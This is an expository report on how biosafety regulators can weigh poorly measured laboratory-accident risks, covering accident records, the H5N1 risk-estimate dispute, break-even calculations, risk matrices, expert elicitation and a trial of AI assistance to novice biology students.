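# Governing Hard-to-Quantify Risks: Expert Judgment, Scenarios, Safety Cases and Precautionary Defaults in Biosafety and AI-Accelerated Research

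## Why laboratory accidents are hard to measure

Biosafety is the prevention of accidental infection, release or other unintended harm from biological work. Biosecurity, a neighbouring field, deals with deliberate harm, such as the theft of a pathogen or the making of a weapon. The people responsible for biosafety have to decide whether a laboratory may grow a particular virus, what equipment its staff must use and when the work has to stop, and they would often like to base these decisions on a number. In many other fields, an inspector measures an emission, a failure rate or a test score and compares it with a threshold to determine what the operator may do. This is metric-driven oversight. It depends on being able to measure the harm, and for laboratory accidents the measurements are mostly missing.

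Biosafety has relied largely on classification and committee review. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, which set out working practices, safety equipment and building features. Level 1 laboratories handle microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 4 laboratories handle agents such as Ebola virus, and their staff work in air-supplied suits or through sealed cabinets. An institutional biosafety committee, usually inside a university, hospital or company, reviews proposed work with hazardous or genetically modified material and decides what containment it needs. Much of the committee's effort goes into preventing laboratory-acquired infections, which people catch through laboratory work. More rarely, a pathogen escapes from the building.

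### What a measure of risk has to contain

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The analyst lists each scenario *s* with its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk is the whole list, the set of triplets {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), …}.

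Kaplan and Garrick dislike the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. It makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million infections equal to the certainty of one infection, and no biosafety committee would treat those two alike. They prefer a curve that shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage. They also concede that any list of scenarios is incomplete, so they add a final entry for everything the analyst has not thought of and ask what probability it deserves.

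Accident probabilities mix chance variation with lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* uses the example of a safety relief valve. How many times the valve will operate before it fails is a matter of chance, but its true failure rate is a fact that engineers may or may not know. Similarly, whether a needle slips in a laboratory this afternoon is a matter of chance, but the staff could find out how often needles slip there over a year, though they usually haven't done so.

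Engineers can often look up failure rates for nuclear plant components. The NRC lecture lists 225 failures of normally running pumps in 59,582,350 hours of operation, or about one failure every 265,000 hours. For service water pumps, it lists 2 failures in 16,292,670 hours. Even that sparse record helps engineers estimate a failure rate, because it includes the hours of operation.

### What 309 infections can and cannot show

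Nobody keeps a worldwide record of hours worked in laboratories. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) made the fullest recent attempt to count the accidents. They searched the medical literature and three online sources for reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 94 usable reports of infection, covering 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths. Separately, they found 16 pathogen escapes from containment.

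It is tempting to turn this into a rate of about 14 infections a year. But the number that reached the review is a product of several things:

*recorded infections = hours of work × infections per hour × share of infections that somebody reports and publishes*

A biosafety committee wants to know the infection rate, which is the middle term on the right-hand side. The review provides only the count on the left. Because the other two terms on the right are unavailable, almost any infection rate is compatible with that count.

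The geography shows how misleading these counts can be. Of the 309 infections, 238 occurred in the United States and five in all of Africa. It seems far likelier that the United States has more laboratories, and that they publish more of their accidents, than that its laboratories are more dangerous. A single outbreak of *Salmonella* Typhimurium among students and staff of teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 US states accounted for 109 of the cases, about a third of the world total.

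The same bacterium also distorts the review's findings on causes. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, account for 69.3% of the infections, and policy advice has cited this figure as evidence that most accidents are avoidable. But the figure mostly reflects *Salmonella* Typhimurium infections in one country, since 150 of the 154 cases fall under procedural error. Among the other 155 people infected, the share drops to roughly 41%, which still makes procedural error the largest single cause.

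The count does provide a minimum of 309 people infected this way, along with a record of how infections happen. Contaminated needles caused nine of the 13 infections with vaccinia virus, and spills caused all 21 infections with *Salmonella enteritidis*. A committee can learn a good deal from this about what can go wrong, but very little about how likely it is.

The number of recorded accidents is a minimum, and no one knows how far it falls below the true number. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023), a policy paper that builds on the same review, reports that most countries do not require laboratories to document or report accidental breaches. Where a rule does exist, a laboratory may record an accident in its own ledger without the report ever reaching a national authority. Workers may keep quiet for fear of reprisals, and governments do not want their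 countries listed among those where diseases have escaped from laboratories. Even honest laboratories miss some infections. Blacksell and colleagues point out that when a disease is circulating widely in the community, it is hard to tell whether a technician caught it at work.

The record also can't show whether infections have become less common, although better practice may well have reduced them. Earlier surveys found nearly 4,000 occupational infections worldwide in the period to 1976, compared with 309 in the newer review, but Ross and Harper explain that the two counts aren't comparable. Key studies in the earlier period also questioned laboratory staff directly and so picked up unpublished accidents, whereas the newer review relied on published reports alone.

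The most severe accidents matter most, but they are rare and so provide the fewest data points. Better reporting would only partly solve this problem. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, released *Brucella* bacteria, reportedly because it had used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people became infected. The review counts this as an escape, separately from the 309. Reported human infections from the other 15 escapes total fewer than 25. An analyst with data only through 2018 would therefore have concluded that escapes infect a handful of people at most, and would have had no data suggesting otherwise.

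Laboratories also differ within the same biosafety level. Ross and Harper note that level 3 includes many clinical diagnostic laboratories as well as large research facilities that run experiments with wild animals. An average across both kinds would not describe either one well. The NRC similarly warns that pooling its pump data increases confidence in the estimate for the whole population of plants, but not necessarily for the plant under study. Such gaps in the data have contributed to the long dispute over how risky research on potential pandemic pathogens is.

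### A question that a trial can answer

An experiment can test whether access to an AI model helps an untrained person do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. This would measure part of the risk of AI misuse in biology, which might seem even harder to measure than accidents because attacks are rarer and attackers hide.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups worked in a real laboratory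 for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no protocols, and they had to work out which materials to use. The people judging the results did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The models did seem to help a little along the way. More of the LLM group succeeded at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and a larger share of the group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that an LLM raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range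 from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to show that LLMs are useless to novices, because far fewer people finished than planned. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with LLMs. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Later work has weakened the result further. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the LLM group with choosing the right DNA fragments. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. Much of the failure that looked like poor lab technique may have been due to bad advice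 from the models. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could have a different result. Results already differ on computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone.

Still, this dispute is about a measurement. The trial had a control group and a known number of people in each arm, and the forecasts were on record before the results came in. Anyone who doubts the finding can describe a better trial.

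The same trial would have been too small to show that laboratory accidents are acceptably rare. Suppose researchers had monitored those 153 people for laboratory-acquired infections and found none. The participants could have worked at most 23,868 hours between them, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero infections in that time is consistent with a true rate as high as one infection per four years of full-time work, which few laboratories would tolerate. Completing a laboratory task is common enough to study in a few hundred people, but infection is presumably too rare.

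### Where the attention goes

Questions with numerical answers are useful to people who must make decisions by a deadline. AI companies must decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and for some time they could rely on biology benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Scores below those of human experts counted as evidence of low risk. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a more recent benchmark that major AI firms use, scores AI agents on biosecurity-relevant tasks. Leading models already match or exceed the human experts on it.

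In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the novice trial reports that its outcome surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial cost $1.9 million. The same person would like to see such trials perhaps twice a year, but warns that this one covers a single threat and is not enough on its own to support a risk assessment.

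Accidents attract less attention than intentional misuse. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, observes in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* that assessments of AI-related biological risk have so far focused largely on misuse. Press coverage has a similar focus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) is mainly about bioweapons and bad actors, and cites a survey in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of a bioweapon or will within two to three years.

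The worst deliberate attack is worse than most accidents, and that alone would justify much of the extra attention that deliberate attacks get. The difficulty of measuring accidents is probably not the main reason for the imbalance, but it probably adds to it. A funder can pay for a trial and get a result, and a regulator can write a score into a rule, but neither can do much with a hazard whose rate nobody knows, even if it harms people every year.

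### When AI speeds up the work

The gap matters more as AI enters ordinary laboratories. In AI-accelerated research, AI designs, plans, runs or interprets biological experiments, which lets laboratories work faster or lets more people do the work. In the work behind *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote and executed a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Laboratories that AI runs with little human help take this automation further.

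GovAI expects AI to increase the volume and speed of biological work and to bring in new actors, including hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories at the margins of the usual safety rules. AI could therefore change every quantity on the right-hand side of the equation above at once. Suppose, for illustration, that it triples the hours of work but halves the infections per hour, because robots take over tasks in which people could prick a finger. Infections then rise by half. If the newcomers also report so little that the published share of infections halves, the recorded count falls by a quarter, and a regulator who watched only that count would wrongly conclude that safety was improving.

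A committee that faces this problem can wait for better data or use methods that do not need a reliable accident rate. Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining, testing and combining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges. Scenario analysis describes step by step how harm could occur, with or without probabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A precautionary default is the rule that applies while the evidence is unresolved, such as "do not start" or "use higher containment". It is paired with a burden of proof, which is the duty to show either that the work is safe or that it is dangerous before the rule changes.

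## Deciding whether a number can settle the question

A rough estimate is good enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. Before a committee commissions an estimate or gives up on numbers, it should take a few minutes to calculate how precise the probability has to be.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a regulator is considering a restriction, such as a ban on one kind of experiment or a move to higher containment. The restriction costs *C* a year and would prevent an accident that does harm *H*. On average it pays for itself if the yearly probability of the accident is higher than

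*p*\* = *C* / *H*

A restriction's break-even probability is its cost divided by the harm from the accident it would prevent. If the restriction costs $2 million a year and the accident would do $20 billion of harm, break-even is 1 in 10,000 a year. An analyst who puts the risk between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2,000 a year is very unsure of it, but the whole range is above break-even and so favours the restriction. A second analyst's range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000 is much narrower but less helpful, because break-even falls inside it.

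The test is to compute *p*\* and check whether the credible estimates all fall on one side of it. If they do, even a crude number can settle the question.

Most restrictions remove only part of a risk. If a restriction halves the chance of an accident, the break-even probability doubles, to 1 in 5,000 in the example. The cost of a restriction also includes whatever the research would have produced, which is much harder to estimate than the price of equipment. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, point out that an analyst can list the steps from a laboratory accident to a pandemic and look for data on each. Nobody can even list the possible outcomes when estimating the benefits of research.

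The break-even formula also relies on probability times consequence, the shorthand Kaplan and Garrick disliked. A regulator who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight can raise *H*, which lowers the break-even, but should do so before seeing the estimates.

### Two estimates 40 million times apart

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. During the dispute that followed, the US government paused funding for such work, and researchers produced two estimates of the accident risk, both starting from the same accident records.

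In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated that each year of this research in one laboratory carries a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. They multiplied the rate of laboratory infections by the probability that one infected worker starts a global spread. US laboratories registered to handle select agents, the pathogens and toxins under the tightest federal control, had reported four infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models and a simulation gave a probability of global spread of 5% to 60%.

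They then estimated the deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and their estimate uses that range and an assumed death rate of 1% to 60% among those infected. Their printed range is 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but these inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The printed 2 million is probably a slip for 20 million, since their expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year follows only from the larger number.

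In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these figures ignored the precautions in his laboratory. He adjusted for them one at a time and concluded that an infection with onward transmission would happen there less than once in 33 billion years. The table lists his steps and the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby made in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

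| Step in Fouchier's estimate | Divides the risk by about | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, per person with access | 14 | Laboratories that handle bacteria stay in the denominator, and people with access spend very different amounts of time inside |
| Airtight cabinets, experienced staff, work in pairs | 10 | No data support the figure |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | The 0.2% rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
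| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Same double counting |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 | No data support the figure, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | The case for the experiments was that ferret results carry over to people |

The first row combines two changes. None of the four infections involved a virus, so Fouchier replaced four with "fewer than one". He also counted risk per person, and his laboratory had ten people with access, compared with an average of 34 in the US records. The changes in the first four rows together lower the estimated chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000, and those in the last three lower the estimated chance of spread by a factor of 20,000. Multiplied together, these two factors account for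 the whole 40-million-fold gap.

The two results describe slightly different events. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a pandemic, whereas Fouchier estimated the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on, which need not lead to a pandemic. Yet he used their 5% to 60% range for global spread to calculate his figure, so it is unclear exactly what it measures. This mismatch is small compared with the 40-million-fold difference between the two results.

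More seriously, Fouchier's multiplication assumes that each safeguard works regardless of the others. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. In one simulation that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, an infection had around a 5% to 15% chance of going undetected. If the chance is 5%, and the safeguards against spread do nothing in those cases, his two factors of 100 together reduce the spread about 20-fold, rather than the 10,000-fold he had counted on. The safeguards also don't help if the virus leaves the building by mistake. In three incidents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently disclosed, staff took dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed that it was inactivated or uncontaminated.

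### Applying the test

Suppose, for illustration, that the harm is the lowest death toll, 17 million, that each death counts as a loss of $1 million, and that stopping the work in one laboratory costs $2 million a year. The harm is then $17 trillion, and stopping the work breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 8.5 million per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is 850 times higher than that, and Fouchier's highest is about 3,900 times lower. With these inputs, the estimates cannot settle the question unless somebody shows that one of them isn't credible.

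Fouchier's estimate depends heavily on three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s. Without them, his method gives a risk between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 330,000, a range entirely above break-even. Removing them entirely would be too harsh, since airtight cabinets and quarantine must reduce the risk somewhat, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that a risk assessor should give some credit for the extra precautions. But a regulator who used the original figure would be relying more on assumptions than on accident data.

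Very low estimates have a further weakness, because the chance that a risk model is wrong may be far larger than the risk it yields. Lipsitch and Inglesby borrow this argument from Toby Ord and colleagues. If the regulator gives Fouchier's reasoning a 99% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being so wrong that the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the combined risk is about 1 in a million. That is well above break-even, and nearly all of it comes from the 1%. Lowering the estimate from one in a billion to one event in 33 billion years therefore barely changes the combined risk.

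Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger case on the accident rate. But that doesn't decide whether the work should stop, because the $2 million leaves out the value of the research. If the lost research were worth $50 million a year, break-even would rise to about 1 in 340,000, and nearly all of Fouchier's stripped-down range would fall below it.

To get around the benefits problem, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that funders add the monetary value of the expected harm to the cost of a grant, through either compulsory liability insurance or a charge set by a central body. Reviewers would then judge, as they do now, whether the science is worth its cost. This is sensible if the risk estimates roughly agree, but with the inputs above, the yearly charge for one laboratory would be at least $1.7 billion on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures and about $500 on Fouchier's.

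### From one laboratory to thirty

A biosafety committee usually looks at one laboratory, but a funder or a national regulator is responsible for many. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, gives a formula for the chance of at least one escape, by which he means an infected worker carrying the pathogen into the community. If each laboratory has a probability *p* of an escape each year, then *n* laboratories working for *y* years have a combined probability of

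*E* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*ny*)

The term (1 − *p*) is the chance that one laboratory goes one year without an escape. Raising it to the power *ny* gives the chance that no laboratory has an escape in any of the years, and subtracting that result from 1 gives the chance of at least one escape.

Klotz used 0.002 for *p*, based on the same four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. At that rate, one laboratory has a 2% chance of an escape in ten years, and thirty laboratories have a 45% chance. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014), an earlier paper, assumed ten laboratories and calculated an 18% chance. With Fouchier's figure of one infection per million laboratory-years, thirty laboratories have a 0.03% chance in ten years.

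Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, objected that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories had done such work. The objection is fair, but it changes the answer less than one might expect, because six laboratories still have an 11% chance over ten years if *p* is 0.002. The disagreement over *p* matters more, and there Fouchier conceded that his factor of 10 for better containment needs further analysis, that vaccines are not readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures cannot stop somebody from stealing a virus.

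The formula assumes that every laboratory has the same risk and that accidents at different laboratories are independent. If all thirty buy the same faulty respirator, they will tend to have accidents together. The formula also doesn't change the break-even test, because restricting thirty laboratories costs roughly thirty times as much as restricting one. It is useful for showing how risk accumulates across laboratories. Thirty committees could each approve a 2% risk in good conscience without any of them seeing that they had jointly accepted a 45% chance of at least one accident.

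### What a clean record shows

Laboratories often defend their safety by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong. Fouchier, for example, noted that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. The strength of that evidence depends on how many laboratory-years it covers.

If the true yearly rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *N* laboratory-years is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*pN*). That chance falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3, so a clean record of *N* laboratory-years gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*N*. Higher rates remain possible, but they would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

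Fouchier had taken zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to mean a rate below 0.05%, dividing 1 by the number of years, *N*. Lipsitch and Inglesby corrected him with the 3/*N* rule, which puts the bound at 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% he was disputing. Even that bound is too low for level 3 virus laboratories, because the 2,044 years include work at other biosafety levels and work with bacteria. Nobody has published the number of years for those laboratories alone.

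For the transmission studies, six laboratories working for ten years without an infection would accumulate 60 laboratory-years, which gives an upper bound of 5% a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to work for 5,000 years without an infection. Unreported accidents weaken the evidence further. If laboratories report only half of their infections, an absence of reports gives a bound of about 6/*N*.

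### Why Gryphon compared risks

The US National Institutes of Health commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to produce an independent assessment of gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new properties such as easier spread. The assessment was finished in 2016 and ran to just over 1,000 pages. The government had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Ritterson and Casagrande explained the following year in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the firm could provide only relative risk.

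Human error was the main obstacle. Gryphon found that most routes to an infection or a release begin with a person's mistake, and that people fail more often than machines. Its median estimate put the chance that someone would respond wrongly to a failed exhaust fan's alarm at about 30 times the chance that the fan would fail. But Ritterson and Casagrande knew of only one set of error rates measured in biological laboratories, and it came from a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. Gryphon borrowed the rest from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no comprehensive record of laboratory incidents, or even a reliable count of its high-containment laboratories.

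A comparison avoids part of this problem. Write the risk of working with a strain as *a* × *s* × *d*, where *a* is the rate of accidental infections, *s* the chance that an infection spreads out of control and *d* the number of deaths if it does. For a modified strain and its natural parent in the same laboratory, the ratio of the risks is

(*a* × *s*₁ × *d*₁) / (*a* × *s*₀ × *d*₀) = (*s*₁/*s*₀) × (*d*₁/*d*₀)

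The risks of two strains can be compared without knowing the accident rate, because it cancels out of the ratio if it is the same for both. Casagrande's 2016 presentation of results, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, gives the example of a seasonal flu strain altered so that existing immunity no longer recognises it. The altered strain is two to three times as likely to escape local control and may cause ten times as many deaths worldwide, which would make its risk 20 to 30 times as high.

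That is enough to justify stricter precautions for the altered strain than for its parent. Gryphon also found that moving modified seasonal strains to biosafety level 3 may offset their extra risk, mostly because staff there wear additional respiratory protection. However, Casagrande said that such ratios cannot show whether an experiment's benefits justify its risk. Thirty times a negligible risk may still be negligible, and there was no agreed risk limit for work with natural strains to compare it with.

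The choice of comparison strain was also a problem. Gryphon's draft compared modified viruses with the 1918 pandemic flu. After the firm accounted for the immunity people had gained from the related 2009 virus, the 1957 strain replaced the 1918 strain as the riskiest natural pandemic flu. Making a virus spread more easily looks like a large increase in risk compared with the 1918 strain as it would behave today, but a small one compared with the 1957 strain.

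Gryphon did include some absolute figures, and Klotz (2015) quotes the draft's calculation in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. The firm knew of no infections in 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal flu, over 20 years. It assumed that three had occurred unnoticed and concluded that an accident might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Three is also the upper bound that the 3/*N* rule gives when no infections are seen in 2,000 laboratory-years. Klotz thought three was too few, since a technician with flu would probably assume they had caught it outside the laboratory.

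Klotz also disliked expressing the result in years between pandemics, which can make a risk sound safer than it is. Using Gryphon's numbers for a bird flu adapted to mammals, he calculated that ten laboratories working for ten years would have about a 1 in 56,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Even that small probability gives an expected toll of about 1,640 deaths when multiplied by the 90 million deaths he assumed for a pandemic. This third estimate works out to about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year, close to the illustrative break-even of 1 in 8.5 million given above.

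Undark's 2022 article *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* reports that Casagrande thought absolute estimates were a bad idea and included them only because the contract required it. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analysis specialist who advised the government's review, told Undark that the work was conscientious but "essentially unauditable" because it was so long and complex. Casagrande partly agreed, and wondered whether two pages on the main risks and benefits would have been better.

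Ritterson and Casagrande argued that most of the missing data were obtainable. They asked for a national system for reporting incidents and near misses, modelled on the no-fault system in US aviation, and for experiments on how often laboratory staff make mistakes and equipment and decontamination fail. They thought $5 million a year, about a tenth of 1% of the budget of the main US institute for infectious disease research, would make a real difference. With estimates of absolute risk, regulators could define each biosafety level by the highest risk it allows, and compare laboratories with other hazardous industries.

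### Scores from one to four

Most biosafety committees have neither Gryphon's budget nor eight months for a study. They commonly use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other, coloured from green to red. One example is CDC's *Semi-Quantitative Risk Characterization Tool for Biological Risk Assessments* (2026), a spreadsheet released in August for clinical and public health laboratories.

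The user scores six likelihood factors from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The agent's ability to survive and spread and the staff's level of training each carry 20% of the weight. Engineering controls, administrative controls, written procedures and protective equipment carry 15% each. Consequence has two factors, the severity of the disease (80%) and the availability of vaccines and treatments (20%). In CDC's worked example, a laboratory testing for H5N1 considers the risk that staff mix up specimens while unpacking them. The likelihood scores are 4, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1, which give a weighted average of 1.95. The consequence scores are 4 and 3, which give a weighted average of 3.8. The spreadsheet then plots the two averages as a point on the grid.

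Risk analysts have criticised matrices like this one for years, and anyone can check their main complaints against the tool's own numbers. One complaint is that the scores are ranks, and adding ranks can put risks in the wrong order. For example, a laboratory that scores 4 for engineering controls and 1 for procedures totals 5, so it looks safer than one that scores 3 for both and totals 6. But if missing engineering controls are ten times as dangerous as good ones, the 4 should be a 10, and the first laboratory is worse by 11 to 6. The scores don't show which order is right. CDC acknowledges the problem and warns users not to read a 4 as twice the risk of a 2.

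Averaging also lets good scores hide a serious gap. A laboratory that handles a highly transmissible agent with no protective equipment, but does everything else perfectly, gets a likelihood score of 2.05, barely above the 1.95 for the specimen mix-up.

For the most dangerous work, the tool's worst defect is that the maximum score is too low. A pathogen that kills only the technician can receive the same consequence score as one that also starts a pandemic. The ability to spread affects only the likelihood score, adding at most 0.6 points. The estimates in the flu dispute differed by a factor of 40 million, which no four-point scale can represent. CDC says the tool may not suit novel, highly uncertain or high-consequence work. It also says the tool's weights come from expert discussion and that nobody has validated them externally.

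Within those limits, the tool can help a clinical laboratory compare the steps of a routine procedure and fix the weakest control first. CDC tells users to support each score with training records, maintenance logs and incident reports, and to score cautiously where records are missing. Reviewing this evidence probably does more for safety than calculating the score. But a score of 1.95 is not a probability, so nobody can compare it with a break-even probability.

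### Choosing a method

An absolute estimate should decide the matter if all the credible estimates fall on the same side of break-even, even after a fair allowance for error in the model. This happens in biosafety. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite level 3 laboratories at one US institute that recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, about 1% per full-time worker per year. Suppose a safer needle costs $100 per worker per year and prevents half of all infections, and an infection costs $200,000. The needle would then break even at an infection rate of 0.1% per worker per year. With only three infections, the 95% range for the true rate is wide, from about 0.2% to 2.8%, but all of it lies above break-even. Unreported infections would strengthen the case for the needle.

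If the estimates fall on both sides, the next question is whether better data could arrive in time. Under the 3/*N* rule, it takes 300 laboratory-years without an event to show that a rate is below 1 in 100 a year. A hundred laboratories could supply those in three years with honest reporting. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 8.5 million would take about 25 million laboratory-years, which no reporting system will ever supply.

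A ranking is the right choice if the work will go ahead anyway and the committee only has to decide which version is safer or where to add protection. A ratio like Gryphon's is better than a score when the options share the same unknown accident rate, because the rate cancels out. If the rates differ, for example because a robot carries out one version and a person the other, they don't cancel and the ratio loses its main advantage. Scores are adequate for routine steps with familiar agents.

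The remaining decisions are about whether to allow the work at all, when credible estimates disagree about whether the risk is above or below break-even and no data will resolve the disagreement soon. The dispute over transmissible flu was an example. A committee has to base such a decision on a non-numerical method, such as a safety case or a precautionary default. Estimates are still useful, because a committee cannot know it is in this position until it has seen how widely informed opinion varies. Two published papers by opposing parties are a poor sample of that opinion, and a committee can get a better one by questioning experts systematically.

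## Eliciting and combining expert judgment

A committee with no data usually asks specialists it knows and tends to believe the ones who sound most confident. Structured expert elicitation replaces this with a documented procedure. The analyst asks several experts the same precise question, gets a range from each, and combines the ranges by a rule chosen in advance. The result is still opinion, but outsiders can inspect how the panel reached it. Some versions also test how well the experts judge their own uncertainty, which most experts do badly.

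### The procedure

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) sets out ten steps, and most other protocols include similar ones. *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large elicitation, which asked 160 experts how much of the illness from 40 hazards, such as *Salmonella* and lead, comes from exposure through food, water, soil, animals or other people.

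The analyst starts by writing a question whose answer somebody could check, such as "In the next 10,000 hours of robotic cell culture at these five laboratories, how many times will live culture touch a worker's skin or eyes?" The answer can be checked as long as the analyst also says who will count. "How risky is robotic cell culture?" is too vague to check. Small ambiguities matter too, so Nane and colleagues told their experts to trace each illness to the food as it came through the kitchen door. Without that rule, one expert might blame a salad and another the raw chicken that had contaminated it on the chopping board.

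The next step is to choose the experts. The Commission suggests four to six main experts from different organisations. They should disclose conflicts of interest, speak for themselves and not their employers, and let the analyst publish their names with their judgments. Recruiting them is hard work. Nane and colleagues contacted 379 people, of whom 196 agreed to take part and 160 gave usable answers. A panel on AI-accelerated research would probably be harder to fill, because it needs experts on the robots and models as well as experts on the pathogens.

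Every expert then receives the same file of evidence and some training. In the foodborne disease study, the experts answered practice questions, saw the true values immediately, and counted how often their ranges had included them. Those whose ranges had missed too often were invited to widen them.

Experts first give their estimates in private, because the first number spoken aloud in a meeting tends to pull the others towards it. Each expert usually gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value. The true answer should fall below the 5% value one time in 20, below the 50% value half the time, and above the 95% value one time in 20. In most protocols, the experts then see each other's answers and discuss the differences, which sometimes arise because they read the question differently. They then revise their values in private. The Commission wants experts to challenge one another but doesn't require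 them to agree, since the aim is to represent the spread of informed opinion.

Finally, the analyst combines the ranges and publishes them with the individual answers, the evidence and the reasoning. The Commission prefers outside reviewers who follow the work from the start, because a reviewer who joins at the end can't fix a badly worded question. It also warns against choosing elicitation just to save money, since doing it properly takes a lot of time.

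### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's model

The main protocols differ in how much the experts talk to each other and in who does the combining.

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again, often over three rounds. It is cheap, works by post or email, and protects junior experts from pressure by senior ones. But answers can converge because people drift towards the middle, even if nobody has given them a good reason to change their answers.

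In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the true value lies within that range. The group discusses the results, each member makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates. The protocol suits a biosafety committee because members without statistical training can follow it and they don't have to agree.

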